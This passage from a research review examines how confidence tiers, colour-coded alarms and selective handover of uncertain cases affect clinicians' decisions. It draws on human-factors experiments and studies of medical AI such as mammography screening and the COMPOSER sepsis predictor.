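In all these comparisons, the user could only repair or not repair. Doctors can usually also look at the scan or the patient. Manzey and colleagues added the option to check the container in three further experiments with 200 students. A check took about eight seconds and always revealed whether the container was faulty.

Being able to check alarms nearly eliminated the cry-wolf effect. Even when 90% of red lights were false, students checked most of them, and no one ignored 90% or more. That group made the right decision on 98% of red lights. The group whose red lights were right 70% of the time made the right decision on only 82%, because they followed more of them without checking. But checking took time. In the three groups with the least reliable alarms, students completed about 61 orders on average, compared with 75 in the experiment without checks.

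Giving students another task affected how they responded more than making each check take about 14 seconds, which had little effect. When 90% of red lights were false, the busier students again ignored most of them. A hospital that relies on staff to verify doubtful results should therefore expect them to verify less on a busy night, even if each check is quick.

The same experiments show how people treat green lights, which matters for any tier that clears cases. When green was right 98% of the time, students hardly ever checked it. When it was right 93% of the time, they checked about 40% of green lights, but those with the extra task checked only about 9% and so let through most of the wrong ones.

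*Supporting Attention Allocation* tested 60 participants with either a two-stage or a three-stage alarm, with or without a way to check the containers.

| Alarm and light | No check possible: answered | Check possible: checked | Check possible: followed without checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two stages, red | about 70% | 92% | 1% |
| Three stages, red | 99% | 37% | 63% |
| Three stages, yellow | 31% | 92% | 1% |

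People did not respond to most yellow lights when they had no way to check them. Given a way to check, they verified nearly all of those cases before acting, which is how a caution tier should work. When checking was possible, errors were equally rare with both alarms, but users of the three-stage alarm completed more orders because they spent less time checking red lights.

How many alarm stages people use seems to depend on how many different actions they can take. When their only choice is whether to act, people tend to treat four colours more like two. If they can also investigate, three colours can produce three different responses. Someone who has no time or means to verify a result may treat an amber label as green.

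### Experiments that found no benefit

Graded alarms do not always save time, even when users can check them. Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey (2015) found that they had no advantage over two-stage alarms once checking became more demanding (*Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*).

In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007), Wickens and Colcombe tested 24 student pilots. The pilots kept a cursor on target, a task that resembled flying, while a display showed nearby aircraft and warned of possible collisions. They could see the raw data throughout. A three-level alert, which added a warning for near misses and borderline conflicts, did not improve their overall accuracy in detecting conflicts. In the first of two experiments, it made their tracking about 7% worse. In the second,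 it made them less accurate at detecting conflicts when the tracking task was difficult.

Wiczorek and Manzey object that these levels reflected the distance between aircraft and so differed from a true likelihood alarm. This is fair, but the middle level covered the cases that were hardest to judge, as an amber tier often does. The pilots could already see the traffic display, so a middle-level alert may have told them little new.

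A more recent test also found a drawback. In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, Zhou (2026) had 18 graduate students look for knives, guns and other forbidden items in X-ray images of bags. Software labelled each image either "danger" or "safe", or used two more labels for doubtful cases, "warning" and "possible safe". The students could see the image and had nine seconds to decide.

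Zhou measured sensitivity, a score for how well someone separates dangerous bags from safe ones, where 0 is guessing. When the software was right 70% or 80% of the time, students' sensitivity did not differ significantly between two labels and four. When it was right 90% of the time, they scored lower with four labels than with two. Their score with four was 1.87, below the 2.56 the software achieved alone, so they were overruling it when it was right.

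Only six students worked at each level of reliability, so this result needs repeating. The drop is also surprisingly large, given that only 16% of images carried one of the doubtful labels at the 90% level. Zhou concludes that designers should match the type of alarm to the software's reliability. A simpler lesson is that a hospital should test its labels with the people who will use them and compare the result with the accuracy of the software alone.

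### How far this carries to clinicians

The largest difference between these experiments and a hospital is the stakes. In the 2014 comparison of two, three and four stages, a student lost four euro cents for each error, whether it was a missed fault or an unnecessary repair. With the losses used earlier for head scans, 100 for a miss and 5 for a false alarm, anyone limited to acting or not acting should act whenever the risk is above 4.8%. They should therefore act even on the least reliable yellow light, which was right 18% of the time.

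Clinicians who know that ignoring a real alarm can kill a patient will probably ignore fewer warnings than these students did. The students also showed some of this caution when they could check an alarm. They readily followed an alarm with a 10% chance of being false but seldom ignored one with a 10% chance of being true, although both errors carried the same penalty.

However, too many alarms are still a problem when the stakes are high. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, cites the 1994 explosion and fires at the Milford Haven oil refinery, where staff had faced a barrage of alarms for five hours beforehand.

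Faults were also far more common in the simulated plant than most emergencies are in a hospital. Suppose only 5% of containers had been faulty and the four-stage alarm had kept the same detector and thresholds.

| Light | Right when 30% of containers are faulty | Right when 5% are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 88% | 46% |
| Amber | 50% | 11% |
| Yellow | 18% | 3% |

Most red lights would then be false, and users might well start ignoring them too. The strict two-stage alarm would have the same problem, because only about 20% of its red lights would be right. A threshold that prevents the cry-wolf effect in the laboratory could therefore easily cause it on a hospital ward.

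Students also learned about their alarm under ideal conditions, with immediate feedback on 100 decisions and then the true figures. A clinician may see a few alerts a week and never hear how some of those patients fared. If responses follow perceived reliability, one recent false alarm could influence them more than a year of good statistics. Giving staff regular figures for each tier would help, though none of these experiments tested that with working clinicians.

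None of the graded-alarm experiments described here tested experienced professionals, though the student pilots came closest. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) tested professionals in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, but with an ordinary two-state aid. They recruited 112 airport security screeners and analysed results from 99. The software put a red frame around anything in an X-ray image that might be an explosive. When it framed a harmless object in a bag that had a knife elsewhere, screeners missed more knives. Training and access to the whole image did not fully protect them from a misplaced alarm. A highlighted region could perhaps mislead a radiologist in the same way, but the study doesn't show how professionals would use an amber tier.

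Surveys offer only weak evidence that people follow alarm levels. In *Nurses’ Clinical Alarm–Related Behaviors and Their Associated Factors* (2026), critical-care nurses in Malawi reported that they respond to simultaneous alarms in order of level, with an average score of 4.38 out of 5. These self-reports may not match what the nurses actually do. Hospital alarm levels also usually indicate urgency, so nurses who follow them may not respond the same way to levels that indicate likelihood.

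When alarms are usually false and operators can't check them, Manzey and colleagues recommend giving operators binding instructions rather than relying on their judgement. Airlines already do this with the cockpit system that warns of an imminent collision. HSE similarly holds that every alarm should have a defined response and leave enough time to carry it out. For a clinical amber tier, that would mean specifying what the doctor should check and allowing enough time to check it. If amber calls for the same action as red or green, the hospital can merge those two tiers without losing information that staff would have used.

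## How confidence labels mislead the people who read them

Hospital staff rarely get the exact figures that the students in the alarm experiments had, and the word "confidence" doesn't help them much. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) asked eight AI chatbot users what the word meant to them. Some thought a percentage was the probability that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source. One assumed that a "very confident" system had already double-checked its answer, so there was no need to check it again. Several switched between meanings within one interview.

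These were lay people aged 16 to 29, but software for clinicians is often no clearer. *Risk and Uncertainty Communication in Deployed AI-based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Gray, Page and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 130 systems that were in clinical use, being tested in clinical settings or open to the public. Of these, 68 expressed uncertainty only as a probability, such as "risk = 70%", which is more than a colour alone conveys but can still be ambiguous. One tool for sleep apnoea, a disorder that interrupts breathing during sleep, gives results such as "30.9%, low risk". Gray and colleagues point out that this could mean that 31% of similar patients have the disorder, that this patient has it on 31% of nights, or that it affects 31% of the patient's time asleep.

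### Green read as "the patient is safe"

A green label means the software's output is probably right. When that output is "no bleed", the label is nearly the same as good news about the patient, and most green labels in an emergency department will be of this kind. Staff can therefore get used to reading green as "safe" and be right almost every time. They will be wrong when the software confidently predicts a death, or when the patient has a problem it doesn't check for. A bleed detector's green label does not rule out a fracture, a tumour or a blocked vessel.

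Some systems already in use could encourage the habit. Gray and colleagues describe one that shows low risk in green, average risk in yellow and above-average risk in red, and another that uses a greener colour for a smaller expected error. A clinician who used both would have to remember whether green referred to the patient's risk or to the expected error.

Even staff who understand the label can rely on it too much when a patient has worrying symptoms. In the earlier prevalence example, a green label divided the odds of a bleed by 20. Suppose the symptoms lead a doctor to put the chance of a bleed at 50%. A green label then lowers the risk to just under 5%, assuming the software does as well on such patients as on everyone else. That is about the same as an average patient's risk before the scan. Few doctors would send somebody home at that risk, but the patient gets the same green label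 as patients at much lower risk.

Wording can prevent much of this misreading. A label such as "No bleed found. This software checks only for bleeding" describes a scan result and is harder to mistake for an assessment of the patient's overall condition.

### Red read as danger

Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses who work in Australian intensive care units. Six of the 14 wanted software to show how certain it was or where it might be biased. Three wanted colour coding to show how badly a patient was deteriorating, and one of them suggested traffic lights. A label that used red for doubt would contradict what those three expected.

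The harm from mistaking a red low-confidence label for a danger warning depends on the result. If the software reports "no bleed" with a red label, a doctor who makes this mistake will look at the scan again, as the designer intended. If it reports "bleed" with a red label, the doctor may take the red as confirmation and call the stroke team, when the designer meant it to signal doubt. Fourteen interviews can't show how often staff would make this mistake, but it is safest to assume that some would.

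Designers can avoid the problem by using colour for the patient's condition and something else for uncertainty. In *Shades of Uncertainty*, Reyes, Massoumi and colleagues (2026) tested a display that shows a two-year forecast of whether a person will stay cognitively normal (green), have mild impairment (blue) or have Alzheimer's disease (red). In one version, a strip at the edge of the picture is black when the forecast is highly uncertain and empty when it is not.

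### Amber read as "probably fine"

An amber label leaves a plausible answer on the screen with no alternative and nothing specific to check, so someone in a hurry may well accept it.

Warren and colleagues tested how much a low-confidence label changes people's opinion of an answer. They showed each of 5,151 American adults a screenshot of one chatbot answer about plant care, a physics problem, or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Half the versions were wrong, and the wrong drug answer gave five times the correct starting dose. Most participants also saw a sign of high or low confidence: a word, a more prominent speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), or a phrase beside a list of sources.

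People rated high-confidence answers at 3.77 on average and low-confidence answers at 3.62, on a scale from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). On average, then, they considered even low-confidence answers more accurate than not. The format of the warning made no significant difference. The researchers attached high and low confidence to both right and wrong answers, so the experiment can't show whether a well-calibrated label would have helped people spot the errors. Participants also gave only their impressions and made no decisions.

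Clinicians in an earlier study took even less notice of the AI's certainty. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024), 116 clinicians distinguished melanomas from harmless moles with help from an AI that showed its reasons and its certainty. Their trust in its predictions averaged 6.95 when it was certain and 6.96 when it was not. Their confidence in their own diagnoses averaged 7.82 when it was certain and 7.69 when it was not. This small gap in confidence may come partly from the images, because their confidence had already differed slightly between the two sets of images (7.54 against 7.47) in a phase when the AI did not reveal its certainty.

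In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) studied 28 American clinicians who diagnosed breast ultrasound images. When the AI gave its suggestion a probability below 90%, the clinicians trusted the suggestion 0.16 points less on a five-point scale than when it came with no probability. They also agreed with it less and took longer to decide. But slowing down helps only if people know what to look for. An amber label can tell them what to check, for instance "Look at slices 14 to 17 before acting".

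### One colour for very different cases

Borderline cases look just like typical ones once they have the same colour. Many deployed systems make this worse because their thresholds have little justification. Gray and colleagues found only 35 papers that explained how a system sorted patients into classes, and 17 of those used arbitrary thresholds. One system labelled risks below 50% low, 50 to 75% medium, and above 75% high, so a patient with a 49% risk would get the same label as one with a 1% risk.

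Reyes and colleagues tested their two-level strip against a version that showed degrees of uncertainty through the strength of the colour, using 37 members of the public and 10 experts in neurology and brain imaging. The graded version made the system seem more reliable and helped people recognise its limits, while the two-level version made them more confident in the moment. These findings are participants' impressions, so they don't show which version leads to better decisions. One possible explanation is that a two-level display hides the borderline cases that would give people a reason to hesitate.

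A designer can keep the tiers and still show how close a case is to the edge of its tier. Some of the systems Gray and colleagues reviewed have a pointer that moves along a coloured bar, and two show the spread of risks across all patients with the current patient marked. A doctor can then see that a result is only just green. Where the score is unstable, a shaded range is better than a pointer, which would suggest more precision than the score has.

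### More trust without more accuracy

People may like a confidence display and work faster with it, yet make no better decisions. Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, asked nine physicians to review outlines that an AI had drawn around infected areas on spinal scans. Each physician judged 30 cases, half of them with a coloured map of the AI's uncertainty. With the map, average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and review time fell from 45.2 to 38.6 seconds.

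Duan and colleagues did not report whether the physicians relied on the right outlines. They had chosen 10 cases where the AI did well, 10 where it did moderately and 10 where it did badly. A useful map should have raised trust in the good outlines and lowered it in the bad ones. An average trust score of 3.8 could mean 4.6 for the 20 better cases and 2.2 for the 10 worst, which would be excellent, or 3.8 for all 30, which would mean that physicians trusted bad outlines more than before. The shorter review time is equally ambiguous, because the map may have drawn attention to the doubtful areas or reassured the physicians that they could stop looking.

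The map did contain useful information. It flagged the error in four of five cases where the AI had obviously failed. About 10% of the outlines below the team's cut-off were unreliable, compared with 71% of those above it. But Duan and colleagues suggest letting cases below the cut-off go on to automated reporting, and an error rate of 1 in 10 is high for results that nobody has to check.

Trust rose most among the residents, the least experienced group (by 0.9 points, against 0.4 for the most senior physicians). With three physicians at each level, this could be chance, but misplaced trust also does the most harm to inexperienced people's decisions. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 21 clinicians judged children's case notes with and without an AI that highlighted signs of autism and suggested a diagnosis. When the AI was wrong, the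 trainees were never right, while fully trained clinicians were right two-thirds of the time. The published percentages imply that these results come from only four and six decisions, respectively, so the exact figures mean little. Participants were highly confident both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. The software showed no confidence tier, so the study can't show whether a warning would have prevented the trainees' errors.

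Even experts can accept an AI's wrong answers despite a warning. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified images of blood cells with an AI that displayed an uncertainty score. They agreed with its wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses.

A displayed confidence can also change how sure people feel. In an experiment with about 200 people, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that their confidence in their own decisions depended more on how certain the AI said it was than on whether its advice was correct. On a seven-point scale, their confidence was about 0.25 points higher when the AI expressed certainty than when it did not, and about 0.14 points higher when it was right than when it was wrong. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) describes people's self-confidence moving towards the confidence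 an AI displays. A hospital that relies on doctors to speak up when they feel unsure therefore can't treat their confidence as an independent check once they have seen the label.

Rezaeian and colleagues report that AI confidence of 90% or more lowered clinicians' accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, which they attribute to over-reliance. This evidence is weak. They also report a larger drop of 8.7 points for low confidence, but list it as far from statistically significant, which is hard to reconcile with the first figure. In addition, all the clinicians went through the stages of the experiment in the same order.

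Confidence labels can also help. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that people who were shown an AI's confidence level followed the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong. Detailed explanations had no such immediate effect. But a rise in trust is no evidence that a label works. A hospital should count how often staff follow right outputs in each tier and how often they follow wrong ones. If a label raises both rates, it has made staff more trusting without making them better at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

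### Colours that some people cannot tell apart

About 1 in 12 men and 1 in 200 women of northern European descent have trouble distinguishing red from green. In a department with ten men of that descent, the chance that at least one is affected is about 58%. Drivers with this condition can tell which traffic light is lit by its position, because red is always at the top, but a confidence label shown as a single coloured dot or border has no such cue.

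Medical displays often rely on colours that readers with red-green deficiency confuse. In the Alzheimer's forecasts, red and green mark opposite ends of the scale, so these readers could mistake severe disease for normal health. The uncertainty maps for spinal tuberculosis use a rainbow scale, which includes both colours.

The autism software underlines sentences in a different colour for each diagnostic criterion, but it also provides a plain list with the criterion's code beside each sentence. Tier labels can likewise always include a word or a distinct shape, such as a circle for green and a triangle for amber. Fixed positions also work if the unlit ones stay visible. Designers can catch many failures by printing the screen in black and white and asking a colleague to name the tiers. Labels that don't rely on colour alone also help anyone reading a faded printout or a monitor in bright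 light.

### The case for colours

A doctor leading a resuscitation has no time to interpret a probability and its interval. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a 20-word warning takes five seconds to read, which adds up to five minutes over 60 results. People soon stop reading text that rarely changes, but they can take in a colour while doing something else.

A colour also gives a team a shared response. If everyone has practised the routine for amber, they can start it at once, whereas a score of 83% may leave them deciding what to do while the patient waits. A nurse can see the colour from across the room and pass it on by telephone in one word. Temporary staff and people working in a second language can learn three colours in a minute.

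Five of the 14 clinicians whom Rahman and colleagues interviewed wanted this kind of simplicity, asking for clear graphics and little text that they could take in at a glance. One junior doctor said that clinicians use the tools that demand the least effort. If a careful display takes so much effort that clinicians don't read it, a crude one that they act on is better.

Percentages also have problems. Most of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred them because they seemed more exact, but some found them vague because nobody had explained how they were calculated. In the larger experiment, participants initially trusted answers with a percentage the least, slightly but significantly less than answers labelled "high" or "low". This may be an advantage, since less trust is better when an answer is wrong.

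These are good reasons to use colour to signal a practised action, but much weaker reasons to use it for confidence, because a team can't rehearse a response to "70% confidence" without knowing what the software found.

### What to show beside the colour or instead of it

Each alternative addresses a different misreading, so a designer may need more than one.

| Display | Example | Misreading it addresses | Main weakness |
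|---|---|---|---|
| Error count | "About 3 in 1,000 green results miss a bleed" | Green as "safe" | Goes out of date when the patients change |
| Required action | "Radiologist must read before discharge" | Amber as "probably fine", red as danger | Fails if no radiologist is free |
| Reason for the doubt | "Movement blurred the lower slices" | Amber as no information | The software may not know the reason |
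| Position on a scale | A pointer just inside the green zone | One colour for different cases | Takes longer to read |
| Shape or word | A triangle marked "CHECK" | Colours that look alike | Does not explain the doubt |

An error count shows that some green results are wrong. If somebody keeps it updated, it also shows changes that a colour hides, such as the nearly fivefold rise in the green error rate in the prevalence example. Gray and colleagues recommend such frequencies because they are easier to understand than bare probabilities, but they warn that a frequency describes a group's average, while the doctor has to decide about one patient. For a patient with alarming symptoms, "3 in 1,000" would be far too reassuring. The label therefore needs to name the group, as in "among all emergency head scans here".

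The simplest way to make amber clear is to state the required action on the label. This keeps the main advantage of colour, which is that everyone responds in the same way. A hospital can easily test the label by showing it to 20 members of staff, asking each what they would do next, and rewriting it if their answers differ. The wording has to suit the time of day, since an instruction to call a specialist is useless when none is on duty.

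Designers should not confuse the reason for the AI's doubt, which tells people where to look, with an explanation of its answer. Explanations often persuade people without making them more accurate. When Chanda and colleagues added explanations to a melanoma AI, clinicians' trust rose by about 18% and their confidence by 12%, but their accuracy rose only from 72.3% to 73.2%. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people were right 49.8% of the time after they saw the AI's answer and 48.8% after they also saw its explanation, although their confidence increased.

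Lay people seem especially easy to persuade. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes a skin disease experiment by Xu and colleagues (2026) in which a language model's explanations were particularly convincing. They often made lay people more confident in wrong answers, according to the trade publication DHInsights, while trained clinicians were much more resistant.

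Explaining the AI's uncertainty could have the opposite effect, but the results so far are mixed. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, the five blood-cell experts were shown why the AI was uncertain. In two of the three groups of cases, their confidence rose for correct predictions and fell for incorrect ones, as it should. In the third group the effect was mixed. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* compared explanations of the uncertainty, explanations of the verdict and no explanation, and found no difference in people's confidence. The first test involved very few people and the second was not about medical images, so a hospital would have to run its own test.

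Prediction sets from conformal methods are another option. For a yes-or-no question, a set with both answers tells the reader no more than "unsure" would, but a list of three possible diseases could remind a doctor of one they had not considered. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that it is still unclear how such sets affect people's decisions compared with other ways of showing uncertainty.

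Most of these studies measured trust, confidence or perceived accuracy, and none counted correct decisions while comparing colours, words, numbers and prediction sets on the same cases. A trial listed by the University of California, San Francisco addresses part of this gap. Clinicians assess patients with chest pain or breathlessness, using either an AI's plain probabilities or probabilities that also account for each patient's risk before the test. The trial also examines whether adding 95% confidence intervals improves their diagnoses. Some of the AI's predictions are deliberately misleading, so the trial can show whether either display helps clinicians recover from a wrong answer.

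## Does handing over uncertain cases make decisions safer?

Withholding a doubtful answer avoids many of these misreadings, because the screen shows no answer to misunderstand. But handing the case to a person makes decisions safer only if four premises hold:

1. The system's errors gather in its low-confidence cases.
2. People do better than the system on those cases.
3. The people who review them have the time and information to do so.
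4. People stay as careful as before with the cases the system does not hand over.

Suppose software has high confidence in its readings of 800 of 1,000 head scans and low confidence in the other 200. The made-up counts below show how many scans are misread under each arrangement.

| Who decides | 800 confident scans | 200 doubtful scans | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 16 | 50 | 66 |
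| Doctors alone | 32 | 30 | 62 |
| Software, with doubtful scans handed over | 16 | 30 | 46 |

The gain disappears if the software's 66 errors fall evenly across all the scans. Handing over 200 scans would then leave about 65 errors. If doctors get 60 of the doubtful scans wrong instead of 30, the total rises to 76 errors, more than the software makes alone. If reviewers can read only half of the doubtful scans, 100 patients wait without an answer.

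The fourth premise matters when doctors also look at the confident scans. If they would normally catch 12 of the 16 errors in those scans but now skim and catch only four, eight more errors get through. That offsets two-fifths of the 20-error reduction from the handover.

### Whether the errors are in the doubtful cases

Breast screening offers a large test of the first premise. As described in RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center applied an AI model to 41,469 old mammography exams from Utrecht. The model estimated both the probability of cancer and its own uncertainty. When the uncertainty was low, the model's answer alone determined whether to recall the woman for further tests. Otherwise the exam went to two radiologists, as all exams do in the Dutch programme.

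The team set the thresholds on half of the data and tested them on the other half. The model was certain about 38% of exams. Its AUC was 0.96 on those and 0.87 on the uncertain ones, so its errors were concentrated in the exams it was uncertain about. The combined system would have detected 6.6 cancers per 1,000 exams and recalled 23.6 women per 1,000, almost the same as two radiologists reading everything (6.7 and 23.9). Of the cancers found at screening, the model would have classified one as normal with certainty, an early cancer that one of the two original radiologists had also passed as normal.

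The test was retrospective, so the handover was simulated. For the uncertain exams, the team used the radiologists' decisions from years earlier, when they were reading the easy exams too. If the model would have recalled a woman whom the radiologists sent home, nobody knows what further tests would have found. Verboom told AJMC (2025), a health-care publication, that the numbers would differ in countries such as the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each exam.

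Some confidence scores separate errors from correct results less well. One brain-bleed detector described earlier gave high confidence scores for most of the bleeds it missed, so handing over only its low-confidence scans would catch few of those bleeds.

### Whether people do better on those cases

Cases that are hard for software are often hard for people too. *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation* (Konuk, Welch and colleagues, 2024) examined this using ultrasound images of ovarian tumours from 3,652 patients in eight countries. Sixty-six doctors had assessed the images, with about 14 doctors per patient, and laboratory examination of the tissue had established the diagnosis.

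Selective risk excludes what happens to the cases the software hands over. Konuk and colleagues instead add the doctors' errors on those cases to the software's errors on the cases it keeps, as in the last row of the table above.

The doctors made more errors on cases where the software was less certain, but the software's error rate rose faster. Below some level of certainty, the doctors made fewer errors than the software, so handing those cases over reduced errors. Above that level, each extra case handed over added errors on average. The best share to hand over was about 5% with one method of estimating confidence and 40% with another.

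On images from types of scanner the software had not been trained on, the joint system's F1 score was about 4% higher than that of either the doctors or the software alone. F1 combines the share of cancers found with the share of cancer calls that are right. The joint system also needed 75% less of the doctors' time. However, these results are for the best threshold for each system, and a hospital would have to choose its threshold beforehand. The software also needed to hand over more cases from unfamiliar hospitals and scanners.

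These doctors, too, had read every case without knowing that any software had declined it, so their results don't show whether people perform equally well after a handover. That depends partly on what the system tells them.

### What to show after the system declines

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested this with photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. The task was to say whether a picture contained an animal. The software was right on 97.8% of the pictures it kept and 57.7% of those it handed over. The researchers chose 80 handed-over pictures, half of which the software had classified correctly, and showed them to 198 people recruited online. Each picture came with one of four messages.

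| Message with the picture | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The AI deferred | 61.9% |
| The AI's prediction | about 56.5% |
| Both | about 59% |

(The last two figures follow from averages that Bondi and colleagues report.) People did better when they were told that the software had deferred, perhaps because they expected a difficult picture and concentrated harder. Showing them the withheld prediction made them less accurate.

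The prediction did harm because people and software tended to make the same mistakes. Without seeing a prediction, people were right on 66% of the pictures the software got right and 51% of those it got wrong. Correct predictions therefore often matched what people already thought, and raised their accuracy by only 5.1 percentage points. People were close to guessing on the pictures the software got wrong, and seeing its prediction lowered their accuracy by 8.7 points. People also followed the software more when they were less sure of their own answers.

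If those two effects stayed the same size, showing the prediction would help once the software was right on more than 63% of the cases it handed over (8.7 ÷ 13.8). Its accuracy on such cases was 57.7%.

By the same figures, people would have been right about 60% of the time on the natural mix of handed-over pictures, hardly better than the software. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their specific results will carry over to other data, uses or levels of expertise. Two experts on Serengeti images also did better when told that the software had deferred, though the predictions affected them somewhat differently.

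A large experiment by Noti and Chen (2023), described in *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026), also supports showing predictions selectively. Participants predicted how defendants would behave before trial. Those who saw the algorithm's score only when it was likely to be more accurate than their own first estimate did better than those who always saw it. But in an online fact-checking experiment, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that the best policy was to hand uncertain claims to people and also show them the AI's prediction. Showing the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of the handover, so a hospital that is unsure which result applies loses little by withholding it.

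### A test with clinicians

The closest medical test gave a less encouraging result. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, 2025) asked 259 American clinicians to choose treatments for patients described in written cases. The patients had acute respiratory failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of the three. Each cause needs its own treatment. The software scored the causes separately, so it could leave one unscored and still show scores for the other two.

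Every clinician first treated three patients without AI. For the next six, one group saw all the software's scores. The other group saw "the model defers to you" in place of scores that were likely to mislead. The researchers knew the right diagnoses and withheld every wrong score, along with a few right ones to make the system more realistic. The table covers only the diagnoses whose scores were withheld from the second group.

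| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Treated without needing it | Needed treatment but did not get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| The misleading score | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| "The model defers to you" | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the score prevented the extra unnecessary treatment but not the extra missed treatment. Overall accuracy was 55%, not significantly different from the 62% without AI, but missed treatment rose significantly. Missed treatment may also be the more dangerous error for these patients. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on medical AI models, cites this result as evidence that deferral shifts errors without removing them.

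Clinicians may have taken "defers" to mean that the software had found nothing, although they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. The scores shown for other causes may also have drawn their attention away from the cause without a score. This could not happen in Bondi and colleagues' experiment, because each picture had only one question. Clinicians who had never used decision-support software missed treatment 13 percentage points more often after a deferral than without AI, compared with 2 points for those who had used it. That comparison was exploratory, and the group that had used such software also contained more physicians and older people.

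The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could have contributed to the later errors. Real patients might also get more careful attention than written cases. But the software in this experiment was far better at detecting its own errors than any real system, which makes the rise in missed treatment more worrying. A hospital could reduce the risk by wording the notice as an instruction, such as "Heart failure not assessed. Check for it yourself", and testing whether staff follow it.

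### Whether reviewers have the time and information

Even in a well-staffed hospital, handing over an uncertain case helps little if the reviewer knows no more than the software. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, while information about the patient's context did. A handover should therefore include the referral note and medical history, which may help the reviewer more than the software's prediction.

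When information is missing, the right response is sometimes to get it. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) lets language models decide, ask for more evidence or pass the case to a clinician. It does not count a handover as a correct answer, because no clinically validated standard exists for when one is appropriate.

COMPOSER, a system that predicts sepsis, can abstain without anyone taking over the case. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early antibiotics improve the chance of survival. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes how COMPOSER compares each patient's latest measurements with stored examples of patients with and without sepsis. If the measurements do not resemble either group closely enough, COMPOSER labels the case "indeterminate" and makes no prediction. The cause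 may be an unusual patient, missing measurements or a data error.

The team tested COMPOSER on the records of 515,720 patients in intensive care units and emergency departments. COMPOSER labelled as indeterminate about 8% of the assessments of patients with sepsis and about 20% of the other assessments. Typically, only about 1% of patients with sepsis had no usable prediction in the period before it developed. In a second hospital's intensive care units, COMPOSER raised 85% fewer false alarms per hour than a simpler neural network set to find the same share of sepsis cases, but its alerts were right only slightly more often (24.3% against 23.0%). An 85% cut in false alarms should have raised that figure to about 67%, so the two measures presumably count alarms differently.

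Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it is not obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate patient differently from a low-risk one. They suggest sorting indeterminate cases by the amount of missing data and the underlying risk score, so that the system can recommend a response such as further blood tests.

When the University of California San Diego introduced COMPOSER in two emergency departments in December 2022, nurses received an alert only if a patient's score was above the threshold. They received no alert for either low-risk or indeterminate patients, so the system abstained on the indeterminate ones without escalating them.

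Patients nevertheless seem to have benefited from the system as a whole. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from before COMPOSER was introduced with 1,152 from the five months after. In the later group, 9.5% died in hospital, while a statistical model that adjusted for season, severity of illness and other factors predicted 11.4% without COMPOSER, a difference of about 22 deaths. Staff completed the recommended set of early treatments 53.4% of the time, against a predicted 48.4%. Each nurse received fewer than two alerts a month, and more than half of the time nurses said they would notify a doctor immediately.

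The evidence that the alert reduced deaths is weaker than the 1.9-point improvement suggests. The death rate before the alert was introduced was 10.3%, so more than half of that improvement depends on the model's prediction that deaths would otherwise have risen. The improvement was significant at only one of the two hospitals, and the study had no comparable department without the alert over the same months. Boussina and colleagues did not report separate outcomes for indeterminate patients, so the study cannot show whether abstention reduced deaths, increased them, or made no difference. At best, abstention may have helped by keeping alerts rare enough for nurses to take them seriously.

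*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version of COMPOSER that hands some uncertain cases to a language model, which reads the clinical notes when COMPOSER's score is near the alert threshold. In 754 emergency visits during live use, this raised the share of correct alerts from 25% to 58%, while the share of sepsis cases detected stayed at 71%. The language model helped because it had information that COMPOSER lacked. However, a score near the threshold reflects a different kind of uncertainty from an "indeterminate" result.

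### Whether people stay careful with the rest

If software hands over difficult cases, a doctor may conclude that all the others are safe. People in the fact-checking experiment put in less effort when they saw a confident prediction, so confident errors can do great damage. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly, but only 46% when a supposed AI system suggested the wrong category.

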